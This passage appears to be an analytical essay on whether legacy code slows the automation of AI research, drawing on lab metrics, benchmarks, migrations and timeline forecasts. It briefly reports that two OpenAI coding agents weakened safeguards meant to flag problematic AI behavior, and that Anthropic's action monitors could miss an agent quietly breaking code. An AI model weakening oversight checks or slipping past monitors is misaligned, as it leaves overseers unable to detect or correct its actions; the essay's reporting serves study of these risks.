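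The index also gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time, according to The Rundown AI. If these weights reflect the time people spend now, a task that agents have almost taken over will count for little, and the index will understate automation. Other features could make it overstate automation. Agents leave a detailed record of their work, while advice an engineer gives in conversation leaves none, so a model that relies on written records may underrate the human contribution. Claude is also rating its own contribution, which may introduce a bias even when a separate copy does the rating.

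The main result for the bottleneck claim is that people and Claude already collaborate on nearly all of this work. Some of it must involve old and poorly documented systems, so agents are at least useful there. But the index doesn't separate work on new code from work on existing code, so the 26% could consist mostly of new evaluations and analysis scripts, with changes to the main training code among the other 74%.

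In August, Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by agents in its live systems, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, about 50 of which reach a human reviewer. Both monitors look for dangerous actions, so they could miss an agent that quietly breaks a data loader.

### Tests on a lab's own past work

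A lab can avoid some of these problems by testing every model on the same tasks from the lab's own history. OpenAI has done this with its employees' pull requests. It used the same method as SWE-bench, but on private code that the model is much less likely to have seen.

OpenAI has also tested models on 20 past research and engineering obstacles that each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets the relevant code and records and has to explain what went wrong. The problem might be a sudden loss of speed or a subtle bug that distorted the training metrics.

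Models from 2025 reproduced roughly half of the pull requests but solved very few of the obstacles. Current models are far ahead of those, so the scores are little guide to what agents can do now. The difference between the two tests is still informative because both use existing private code, but the obstacles had already held up OpenAI's own engineers. A low score on the obstacles doesn't imply that agents are worse than people at working with old code, since the test leaves out everything that people solved quickly.

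The latest public rating comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its newest models, which assesses whether they could speed up AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra reached the High level but its companion model, Sol, did not. When OpenAI introduced this level in 2025, a model qualified if it helped as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

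A mid-career engineer would be able to change existing systems, so the rating is some evidence against a severe brownfield gap. But it describes the model's overall effect, and an agent that was very good at writing new experiments but poor at modifying the training system could help researchers just as much on average.

### What the labs' figures leave out

How engineers choose tasks for agents is a particular problem for the bottleneck claim. If engineers learn that agents always break a certain module, they stop giving agents work there, and the failures disappear from the data. The lab's overall success rate then goes up, although agents are no better at the module. This is most likely in old systems with the worst hidden constraints. The serving figures suggest that it doesn't always happen, since researchers still give agents work that the agents complete alone only a quarter of the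 time. A failed attempt may take so little effort that trying is still worthwhile.

OpenAI's method of judging success in September may also have favored agents. A model graded the tasks, and OpenAI counted only those whose outcome it could establish. A task with a clear outcome is more likely to have had a good verifier, which the agent could also have used. Many changes to old, badly tested systems would have dropped out of the sample because nobody could tell whether they had worked.

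Some damage may also appear only after a task has passed grading. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A weakened safeguard produces no error message, so checking that the program still runs would not reveal the change.

Claims about productivity have similar weaknesses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the large gain that Anthropic's staff reported from one of the company's models. It calls for credible measurements inside the company, which it argues would be hard but doable to get.

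Outsiders can check little of this. Public knowledge of research automation comes almost entirely from what CSET calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic did let METR examine its internal evidence, but redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, proposes a more systematic set of measurements. These include how researchers spend their time, how much of a lab's research spending goes to capital such as chips rather than staff, and how often AI systems subvert human control. The labs' reports already cover some of this. OpenAI, for instance, publishes the value of the AI its researchers use and estimates how many workweeks they contribute to each research area. Its estimate for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

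A breakdown by research area doesn't show how much of the work involved existing systems. One person on a safety team might spend the week building a new evaluation while another repairs the shared monitoring code. OpenAI's repositories contain some of the missing information, because they record whether each change added new files or edited old ones, and how many other programs depend on the edited code. The lab could combine those records with its existing estimates of task length and success.

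## Can labs make their systems easier for agents?

Labs can fix much of what makes existing code hard for agents, and agents can do most of the work. This counts against the third and fourth premises of the bottleneck claim, that the gap will last and that labs can't work around it. But every remedy works best on code that is easy to check, and the code that controls large training runs is among the hardest to check.

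### Writing down what engineers know

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent what it can't see. Most coding agents read an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, before they start work. In the checkpoint job, where an agent changes a training system so that runs can restart on fewer chips, it might be enough to add one sentence explaining that the data loader's count is valid only for a fixed number of chips. The agent would then know to convert the count.

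*Evaluating AGENTS.md* found that such files barely affected success but raised the cost of a task by about a fifth. Agents can often work out what a guide contains by reading the code. A sentence about a constraint that agents can't infer from the code should help more, but somebody has to realize that it needs writing down, and the author of the data loader had no reason to think about checkpoints.

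The OpenAI team that built a product without writing code by hand began with one big instruction file. According to Lopopolo, this failed because the file crowded the task and the code out of the agent's context, agents couldn't tell which rules mattered, and the file went out of date almost immediately. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, plans and specifications. Automatic checks look for broken links and outdated pages, and a "doc-gardening" agent regularly searches for text that no longer matches the code.

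In a talk about the project, Lopopolo recommends giving the agent each rule when it becomes relevant, for example in the error message of a failed check. A lab could add a check that fails when someone changes the checkpoint format without updating the script that converts checkpoints for serving. An agent that had never found the script would learn about it from the error message before merging the change.

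Agents can also write missing documentation, as Meta's did when they read every file in its data pipeline. Tools that do this for old code are less common than tools for planning new software. *From Prompt to Process* (De Macedo, 2026) compares six frameworks that organize agents' work, and only Reversa, which De Macedo created, starts from an old system and recovers a specification from it. De Macedo found no benchmark that tests such a process from start to finish, and warns that specifications drift away from the code and that people trust generated documents too much. A recovered specification can also turn mistakes into rules. If the online shop's checkout rounds prices down by accident, the specification will require rounding down.

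Tests are harder to ignore than documents, and they usually fail when they become outdated, whereas an old document can mislead agents for months. On FeatureBench, two agents solved three to six times as many tasks when they could see the tests. For the checkpoint job, a test could save a checkpoint from a small run on eight chips, restart the run on four, and confirm that the model processes each remaining passage exactly once.

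The test would use little of a lab's computing power. If it took 30 minutes and ran for 1,000 changes a day, it would keep about 167 chips busy around the clock, while a single large training run uses thousands. Knowing what to test is harder. An agent that doesn't know that the count depends on the number of chips may never think of this test, and some faults appear only at full size.

### Training models on the lab's own code

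Training a model on a lab's code would let it use the lab's private libraries without looking them up. If the training data also included old changes and the discussions around them, the model might learn why some odd-looking code is there.

There seems to be no public before-and-after test of such training at a leading lab. The closest evidence is a record of how well OpenAI's models predict the company's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published this record to argue that AI companies should compare their models by this kind of prediction and use it in shared safety standards.

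The measure is called log-perplexity, and Raschka (2026) explains how to compute it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Suppose the code contains the comment "load the latest checkpoint". The tester shows the model "load the latest" and notes the probability it gives to "checkpoint" as the next token. The tester does this for every token in the text and averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means the model predicted the text better.

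Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. That means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. The acceleration may be less clear than it looks, because the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a suspicion that the curve's shape is an artifact, but doubts that it is.

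OpenAI kept this code out of the models' training, so the record doesn't show what training on it would achieve. But newer models predict the company's private code better than older ones do, which should help them guess how an unfamiliar library works.

But a model that predicts code well can still be unsafe to let change it unsupervised. Log-perplexity is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with hidden constraints. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on such a constraint, and the model's probability of predicting it rises from 1% to 99%. The average falls by less than 0.0005, or about one day's progress at the current rate. A model also scores well by predicting whatever the engineers wrote, including their mistakes. And the checkpoint job requires new code for a case the old code never had to handle.

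OpenAI's models show that two models can predict text about equally well but differ in capability. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar log-perplexity, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. GPT-4o and o3 also predict about equally well, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores on a general measure of capability as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this later stage of training, which teaches models to write code among other things, does not affect the prediction measure.

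Reinforcement learning on the lab's own past changes may therefore be more useful than having the model read the code. OpenAI has already turned its employees' pull requests into tests for models, and a lab could also train models on similar tasks. It would then need fresh tasks for testing, since the model might remember the answers to those it trained on. The lab would have to repeat the training as the code changed, and it probably wouldn't want to sell access to a model that could recite its private code. The training would also favor changes with good tests, so agents would learn least about the worst-tested systems.

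### Building new systems for agents

A lab can also build new systems to suit agents from the start. Lopopolo's team made its first commit to an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. Three engineers averaged 3.5 pull requests each per day, and that rate rose as the team grew to seven. According to a podcast with Lopopolo, the rate with newer models was 70 per engineer per week, about four times the earlier average.

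Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and a clear structure. The engineers then spent much of their time on what Lopopolo calls the harness, the documents, tools and checks around the agent:

- Each change could run in its own copy of the product. The agent could click through the copy and read its logs, so it could reproduce a bug and confirm the fix.
- The code had a fixed set of layers, and automatic checks rejected any dependency in the wrong direction.
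- Decisions made in chat went into the repository, because an agent can't use what it can't find.
- Agents sometimes rewrote part of a public library when its behavior was hard to inspect.

These measures address several properties that make a system brownfield, including missing documentation and weak tests. The project also suggests that size alone doesn't necessarily stop agents. After five months, the codebase was about twice the 500,000 lines that forecasters used as a milestone in 2025, and the team was merging changes faster than before.

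The conditions were unusually favorable, though. The code had no earlier history, so the team could record decisions as it made them instead of recovering them from people who had left. The product was internal and easy to correct. Few checks could block a merge, human review was optional, and the team often fixed problems afterwards, on the principle that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". But for code that controls a training run, a correction can mean repeating weeks of computation. Lopopolo cautions against expecting similar results elsewhere without a similar investment. On the software writer Martin Fowler's website, a comment about the project says that harnesses try to make developers' experience explicit but "can only go so far".

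### Rewriting old systems

Agents could also rewrite the systems a lab already has. In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky argued in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* that a software company should never rewrite a working program from scratch. Netscape had done this with its web browser and gone almost three years without a major release, while its market share collapsed.

Spolsky thought programmers were too eager to rewrite because code is harder to read than to write, which makes other people's code look worse than it is. Many of the ugly parts are bug fixes, which a rewrite throws away. For example, a line may exist because the program crashed on computers with little memory, and finding the cause may have taken weeks. Spolsky also saw no reason to expect the second version to be better, since its programmers might not have worked on the first.

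Recent migrations have greatly weakened the argument about time. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing 32-bit identifiers with 64-bit ones. *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* (Covey-Brandt, 2025) describes how Airbnb moved its interface tests to a new library. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes translating part of a web browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust.

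| Migration | Size | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 595 changes containing 93,574 edits | Three developers over 12 months, about half the estimated time by hand | The model wrote 74% of the changes |
| Airbnb | About 3,500 test files | Six weeks, against an estimate of 1.5 years by hand | Automation handled 97% of the files, and people finished the rest |
| Ladybird | About 25,000 lines of Rust | About two weeks | No new failures in about 65,000 tests |

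These were favorable cases. Google and Airbnb made similar changes many times, and Kling directed the agents closely and required the new code's output to match the old code's exactly. Companies are also more likely to write about migrations that went well. But none of the three had to stop releasing software for years, and MirrorCode shows that agents can rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code.

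Spolsky's point about lost knowledge is stronger. A lab can keep the old system running, give both versions the same inputs and compare the outputs, which will preserve every fix that the inputs trigger. But if a fix matters for only one input in 100,000, 10,000 random inputs have about a 10% chance of triggering it, and a 95% chance requires about 300,000. An agent can run that many through a text filter overnight, but a lab can't restart a large training run 300,000 times.

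A small mismatch can matter too. The agents that rebuilt STAR, the genetics program, matched its results for more than 99.8% of test reads. A data loader with about the same accuracy would return the wrong passage once in every 500 tries, and a lab would want to fix it.

Agents can rewrite a system so that it behaves exactly as before and still not record why it behaves that way. If they rewrite the ten-year-old shop's code and check that all its outputs match the original's, the sales tax will stay in the ninth column of the nightly file. But the next agent still won't be able to tell from the code that an accountant's spreadsheet depends on it. A lab that rewrote its system this way would have tidier code, but the constraint would still be hidden.

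Spolsky recommended improving old code piece by piece instead, and cheap labor makes that easier too. A lab could replace the data loader this month and the checkpoint code next month, comparing the old and new versions each time. If something went wrong, the lab would know which piece to suspect.

### Do new systems stay easy?

OpenAI's new codebase soon needed cleaning because Codex copied the patterns it found there, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, removing what they called "AI slop".

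*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of decay. It is the benchmark for which Snorkel AI publishes scores, and each of its 196 checkpoints is a stage of a growing specification. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. It then has to support JavaScript and C++, add more complex search patterns, add automatic fixes, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but it has no memory of writing that code and can't see the hidden tests. An agent that built Python into every part of the tool at the start will have to rewrite much of it to support the other languages.

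Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than ten independent paths. They calculate each function's complexity by multiplying its number of independent paths by the square root of its length in lines.

A program might have one 100-line function with 20 paths and five 25-line functions with four paths each. The large function would count for 20 × 10 = 200 and each small one for 4 × 5 = 20, so erosion would be 200 out of 300, or 0.67, which is close to the average for agents' code.

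| | Agents' code | 473 human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Projects in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints because the agent kept adding nearly identical branches. The comparison of growth rates is less reliable than the averages because each agent step adds a new feature, while each step in the human projects is the gap between two randomly sampled commits, which could contain much more or much less work.

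None of the 15 models passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. The best of them, GPT-5.5, fully passed 14.8% of checkpoints, and GPT-6 Astra has since done only slightly better. The scoring is strict because each checkpoint includes the tests from all earlier ones, so a single early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. When Orlanski and colleagues left out the earlier tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%. Across all models, the pass rate for core behavior fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Later checkpoints may simply be harder, so these trends don't prove that bad code caused the failures.

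A second experiment suggests that untidy code wasn't the main cause. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a prompt listing wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But it fully passed only 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%, and neither of the other models fully passed more checkpoints than before. If untidy structure had been holding the agents back, cleaner code should have helped. Trivedi and Schmitt likewise found that messy code made no difference to agents' success, and in the study of code that agents had already changed, the disadvantage disappeared when that code passed all earlier tests. For agents, keeping a new system working may matter more than keeping it tidy, though engineers who review the code may disagree.

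The prompt also mostly failed to stop code from getting worse over time. It gave agents a cleaner start, but only GPT-5.4's code was in better shape at the end than at the beginning. To deal with this buildup, Lopopolo's team replaced its Friday cleanups with background agents that regularly look for code that breaks the team's rules and propose small repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. SlopCodeBench has no cleanup rounds, and its longest problems have only eight checkpoints. Lopopolo's team had five months of experience when it published its account, and didn't yet know how well the structure would hold up over years.

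## How much could the gap delay an intelligence explosion?

A brownfield gap would probably delay an intelligence explosion by months. The delay could reach about three years if agents also improved only half as fast on existing systems as on new ones, but there is little sign of a difference that large. The gap would cause no delay if something else held back automated research for longer, such as a shortage of computing power or agents' poor research judgment.

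### How slow work limits the total speedup

Suppose a research project takes 100 days without AI. People spend 60 of those days changing existing systems and 40 writing new code. If agents make the first kind of work 1.5 times faster and the second 10 times faster, the project takes 40 days plus 4 days, or 44 in total. The overall speedup is 100/44, or about 2.3 times.

This is another example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. If a share *p* of the work goes *a* times faster and the rest goes *b* times faster, the total speedup is 1 / (*p*/*a* + (1 − *p*)/*b*).

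Even if agents wrote all the new code instantly, the project would still take 40 days, a speedup of 2.5 times. Improving agents at work on existing systems would help much more. If they made that work 3 times faster instead of 1.5 times, the project would take 24 days, a speedup of 4.2 times.

All of these inputs are assumptions. Nobody has published the share of research work that involves existing systems, or separate speedups for the two kinds of work. The table shows how the result depends on that share if new work still goes 10 times faster.

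| Share of work on existing systems | Total speedup if that work goes 1.5 times faster | Total speedup if it goes 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 60% | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Amdahl's law also assumes that the lab needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. If researchers can do more of the fast kind and less of the slow kind, the slow kind limits the total speedup less. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is 0 when the proportions are fixed. At an elasticity of 1, researchers keep spending 60% of their time on existing systems, so they do far more new work than before. The total speedup is then 1.5^0.6 × 10^0.4, or 3.2. At an elasticity of 2, it is 4.9.

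Substituting prototyping for integration is probably easy early in a project and hard at the end. A lab can test 500 ideas in fresh code instead of 50 and integrate only the best, which gets more out of each slow integration. But to use sparse attention in its main model, the lab still has to integrate it into the existing code, however many prototypes it has built.

### From a gap to a delay

How long the gap delays an intelligence explosion depends on how fast agents are improving. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to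 score.

Suppose agents' horizon on existing systems is one-eighth as long as on new ones, and both horizons double every 3.6 months. The horizon on existing systems has to double three times to reach today's greenfield horizon, which takes 10.8 months. As long as both keep doubling at that rate, agents will be 10.8 months behind on existing systems, however long the tasks become.

The delay is much longer if the horizon on existing systems also grows more slowly. Suppose automating research requires a horizon 16 times today's greenfield horizon. Agents need four doublings to reach that target on new systems, which takes 14.4 months at 3.6 months per doubling. They need seven doublings on existing systems. If each of those takes 7.2 months, agents reach the target after 50.4 months, 36 months later than on new systems. The next table gives the delay for the same target under other assumptions.

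| Doubling time on existing systems | Delay if the horizon there starts 2 times shorter | Delay if it starts 8 times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 10.8 months |
| 4.5 months | 8.1 months | 17.1 months |
| 5.4 months | 12.6 months | 23.4 months |
| 7.2 months | 21.6 months | 36.0 months |

The delay depends more on how fast agents improve at brownfield work than on the size of today's gap. Agents that start 2 times behind on brownfield work and improve at it half as fast as at greenfield work would automate AI research later than agents that start 8 times behind but improve at both equally fast.

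One estimate of the starting gap comes from Greenblatt, who guessed in the Redwood Research post that agents' horizon was 2 or 3 times shorter on random internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's tasks, and that this difference wasn't growing rapidly. The difference implies a lag of 3.6 to 5.7 months and includes everything that makes internal tasks harder, not just old code. The gap could be larger if agents are compared with engineers who know the system. Lifland and Jurkovic cite a finding that outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders to resolve issues in METR's own repositories. An agent that works like a skilled newcomer would look that far behind on short tasks. The difference should shrink on longer tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn the code.

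OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a crude estimate of the doubling time inside a lab. If I fit an S-shaped curve to each month's two figures, the length of task that agents finish alone half the time rises from about 50 minutes to about 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. Each curve rests on only two points, and the tasks mix new and existing code. Researchers may also have delegated harder work as the year went on, in which case agents improved faster than this. Even without adjusting for that, the estimate is closer to 3.6 months than to 7.2 months.

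### How forecasters have allowed for it

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast supported *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Their allowance of three months for complex codebases came from a series of guesses. Compared with the previous milestone, this one involved about 25 times as much code in the files to be changed and about twice as many changed lines. Lifland treated this as a fourfold increase in size, or two doublings. At three months per doubling, the total was six months. Lifland halved it because agents should learn to handle more code faster if the tasks don't get harder in other ways.

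The 80% interval ran from half a month to 18 months. FutureSearch allowed 11 months, with an interval of 2.4 to 33.9 months. Its forecasters also said it wasn't clear how much harder it is for AI to fix bugs in a program of a given length than to write the program, so one of the most detailed forecasts of its time left the greenfield–brownfield question open.

Complex codebases made up about 7% of the total distance in Lifland's forecast and 15% in FutureSearch's. A broader estimate would also include working without supplied feedback, handling several connected codebases, and learning the lab's own projects. Adding the medians for all four gives about 12 months of progress at the 2024 pace for Lifland, 8 for Jurkovic and 34 for FutureSearch. If progress is now twice as fast, those become about 6, 4 and 17 calendar months. The true medians of these totals would be somewhat higher, because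 each guess has a long upper tail.

Later models from the same group no longer add up separate gaps, so they don't estimate the codebase gap on its own. They forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) based the date on time horizons. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder needed to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but cut this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. This change and faster recent progress moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast included any brownfield gap only implicitly, in the guess about the required horizon.

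*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo assumed that the current speedup was 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. Under these assumptions, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The three forecasters' overall medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

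This method accounts for existing systems better, because lab engineers spend part of their time working on them and the measured speedup includes that work. But extending the trend assumes the speedup has no ceiling. In the 100-day project, if the speedup from agents on existing systems stayed at 1.5 times, the total speedup would level off below 2.5 and never reach 20. If the speedup on existing systems also grew at Kokotajlo's rate, it would rise from 1.5 to 3 in ten months and reach 10 in about 21 months.

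This spring, Greenblatt gave a 30% probability that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028 in the sense that a leading lab would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. He raised his probability of full automation by then, where losing the researchers would slow the work by only about 5%, from roughly 15% to about 26%. But as Mowshowitz notes, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above that.

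### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's public estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

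Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks other factors played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Existing systems could therefore be slowing some of the work without stopping the acceleration, and outsiders wouldn't know.

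#### What the acceleration implies about existing systems

Doubling overall progress requires a much larger speedup for researchers. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.

1. AI capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
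2. Better algorithms require both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when progress is fast, so the speedup needed today may be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12, but Cotra's calculation doesn't depend on their reports.

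The same reasoning implies a limit on how much slow work can remain. The next table applies the first two steps to METR's estimates. It assumes that algorithms accounted for half of earlier progress and that AI caused 80% of any acceleration. The last column uses Amdahl's law and assumes that all other work takes no time.

| Pace of progress compared with before | Labor speedup needed | Largest share of work that could still be going only 1.5 times faster |
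|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | Any share |
| 1.4 | 2.7 | 56% |
| 1.9 | 6 | 25% |
| 2.9 | 16 | 9% |

At METR's main estimate of 1.9, the 100-day project can't realistically represent work at Anthropic. If 60% of the work there involves existing systems, agents must be making that work at least 3.6 times faster. If agents make it only 1.5 times faster, it can be at most a quarter of the total. Easier substitution doesn't change this conclusion much. With an elasticity of 1 and 60% of the work going 1.5 times faster, the other 40% would have to go almost 50 times faster.

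This is the best available evidence against a severe bottleneck, because it starts from how fast the models improved rather than how much code agents wrote. At the low end of METR's range, however, it is consistent with a bottleneck of any severity. The acceleration may also have come partly from research directions that rarely touch the main training systems, or from easier problems. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks some of the recent speedup came from progress getting easier, for example in reinforcement learning. If so, labor sped up by less than the table suggests.

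Bot Mutiny reports one finding that fits the bottleneck claim better. METR thinks AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". Those parts presumably include the shared systems for large training runs. But agents with poor research judgment would fall short on those parts even if the codebase were new.

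### Will the acceleration continue?

Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which she calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year. It holds only if the acceleration compounds, meaning that better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI sooner, so each improvement takes less time than the last.

The AI 2027 group also moved its forecasts earlier because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, the chance of a figure that high by November was below 4% even under their most aggressive model. They published quickly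 and warn that their modeling may contain errors.

One method extends the trend in Anthropic's automation index and gives a date of late 2027, while another extends the trend in self-reported speedups and gives mid-2028. The first assumes that the tasks agents haven't yet taken over are no harder than the ones they have. If old training systems make up much of the remaining work, the trend in the index will flatten before full automation.

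Other AI researchers, such as Ege Erdil, expect a much longer wait. Even forecasters with early medians have been very unsure of the date. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Lifland's 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A 10.8-month delay is small compared with that range. A brownfield gap could account for a delay of decades only if agents almost stopped getting better at working on existing systems.

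A political decision could also matter more than the gap. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies in September to improve their models more slowly.

### Computing power as the bottleneck

Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and agents can't create more of it by working faster. In the feedback loop Davidson describes, better AI provides more research labor, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI. A shortage of compute could stop the extra labor from adding to research effort. METR's assessment counts against the strongest version of this view, because progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. A shortage could still appear later, for example if some new algorithms work only in larger models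 than a lab can afford to train. Davidson thinks the evidence for an intelligence explosion is stronger than before but says it "could go either way". Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress 2 to 3 times faster.

A thought experiment supports a much larger figure. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp is like a future leading lab. SlowCorp has 50 times less time than NormalCorp, a fifth of the staff, and nobody better than today's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 50 times more time than NormalCorp, 50 times the staff, and only world-class researchers. Greenblatt expects NormalCorp to match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of NormalCorp's time. If losing labor slows progress that much, gaining labor should speed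 it up about as much, and Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times faster than NormalCorp.

The comparison may not be symmetric. In Greenblatt and Lifland's example, growing wheat takes both land and water, so a farmer with 100 times less water grows far less wheat, but one with 100 times more gains little. They doubt that labs are at a similar point with labor, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and labor has stayed useful. The thought experiment also assumes that AutomatedCorp's researchers are excellent at everything. Agents that were fast in new code but slow in old code would add much less.

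If compute is a serious bottleneck, the brownfield gap matters less. Suppose the 100-day project includes 30 days of waiting for experiments, which agents can't shorten, and people split the other 70 days between existing systems and new code as before.

| Speedup on existing systems | Total speedup without waiting | Total speedup with 30 days of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
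| 10 (no gap) | 10 | 2.7 |

Without any waiting, closing the gap makes the project 4.4 times faster. With the waiting, it makes the project only about 1.6 times faster.

### Research judgment as the bottleneck

Agents also have to choose good experiments and interpret the results correctly. When Greenblatt tried to automate small AI safety projects this spring, poor judgment was the biggest obstacle. Agents made somewhat bad choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. He thought judgment was improving much more slowly than agents' general abilities, possibly because it depends on pretraining, where progress was 2 to 3 times slower than in AI overall. The Princeton-led team later saw similar failures in agents that had done all their own engineering.

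In the spring, Greenblatt thought it would take at least several years for AI to use expensive experiments as well as the best human experts. That now looks less certain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues adjusted their model to match METR's estimate of the acceleration, and in its median run AI already had the research judgment of a median researcher by September 2026. But they inferred this from the pace of progress rather than measuring judgment directly.

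The delays from different bottlenecks overlap. If agents take 24 months to match researchers' judgment and 18 months to master lab codebases, the brownfield gap doesn't delay full automation. If matching researchers' judgment takes only 12 months, the gap delays full automation by six months.

The bottlenecks from compute and existing code also partly overlap. Greenblatt points out that optimizations to many parts of a full-scale training run are hard to verify, because checking that a change is correct and efficient requires expensive experiments. Even an agent that knew every undocumented rule in the checkpoint code would have to wait for a large run to restart before it could be sure its change worked. A forecast with separate delays for existing code and scarce compute would count that wait twice.
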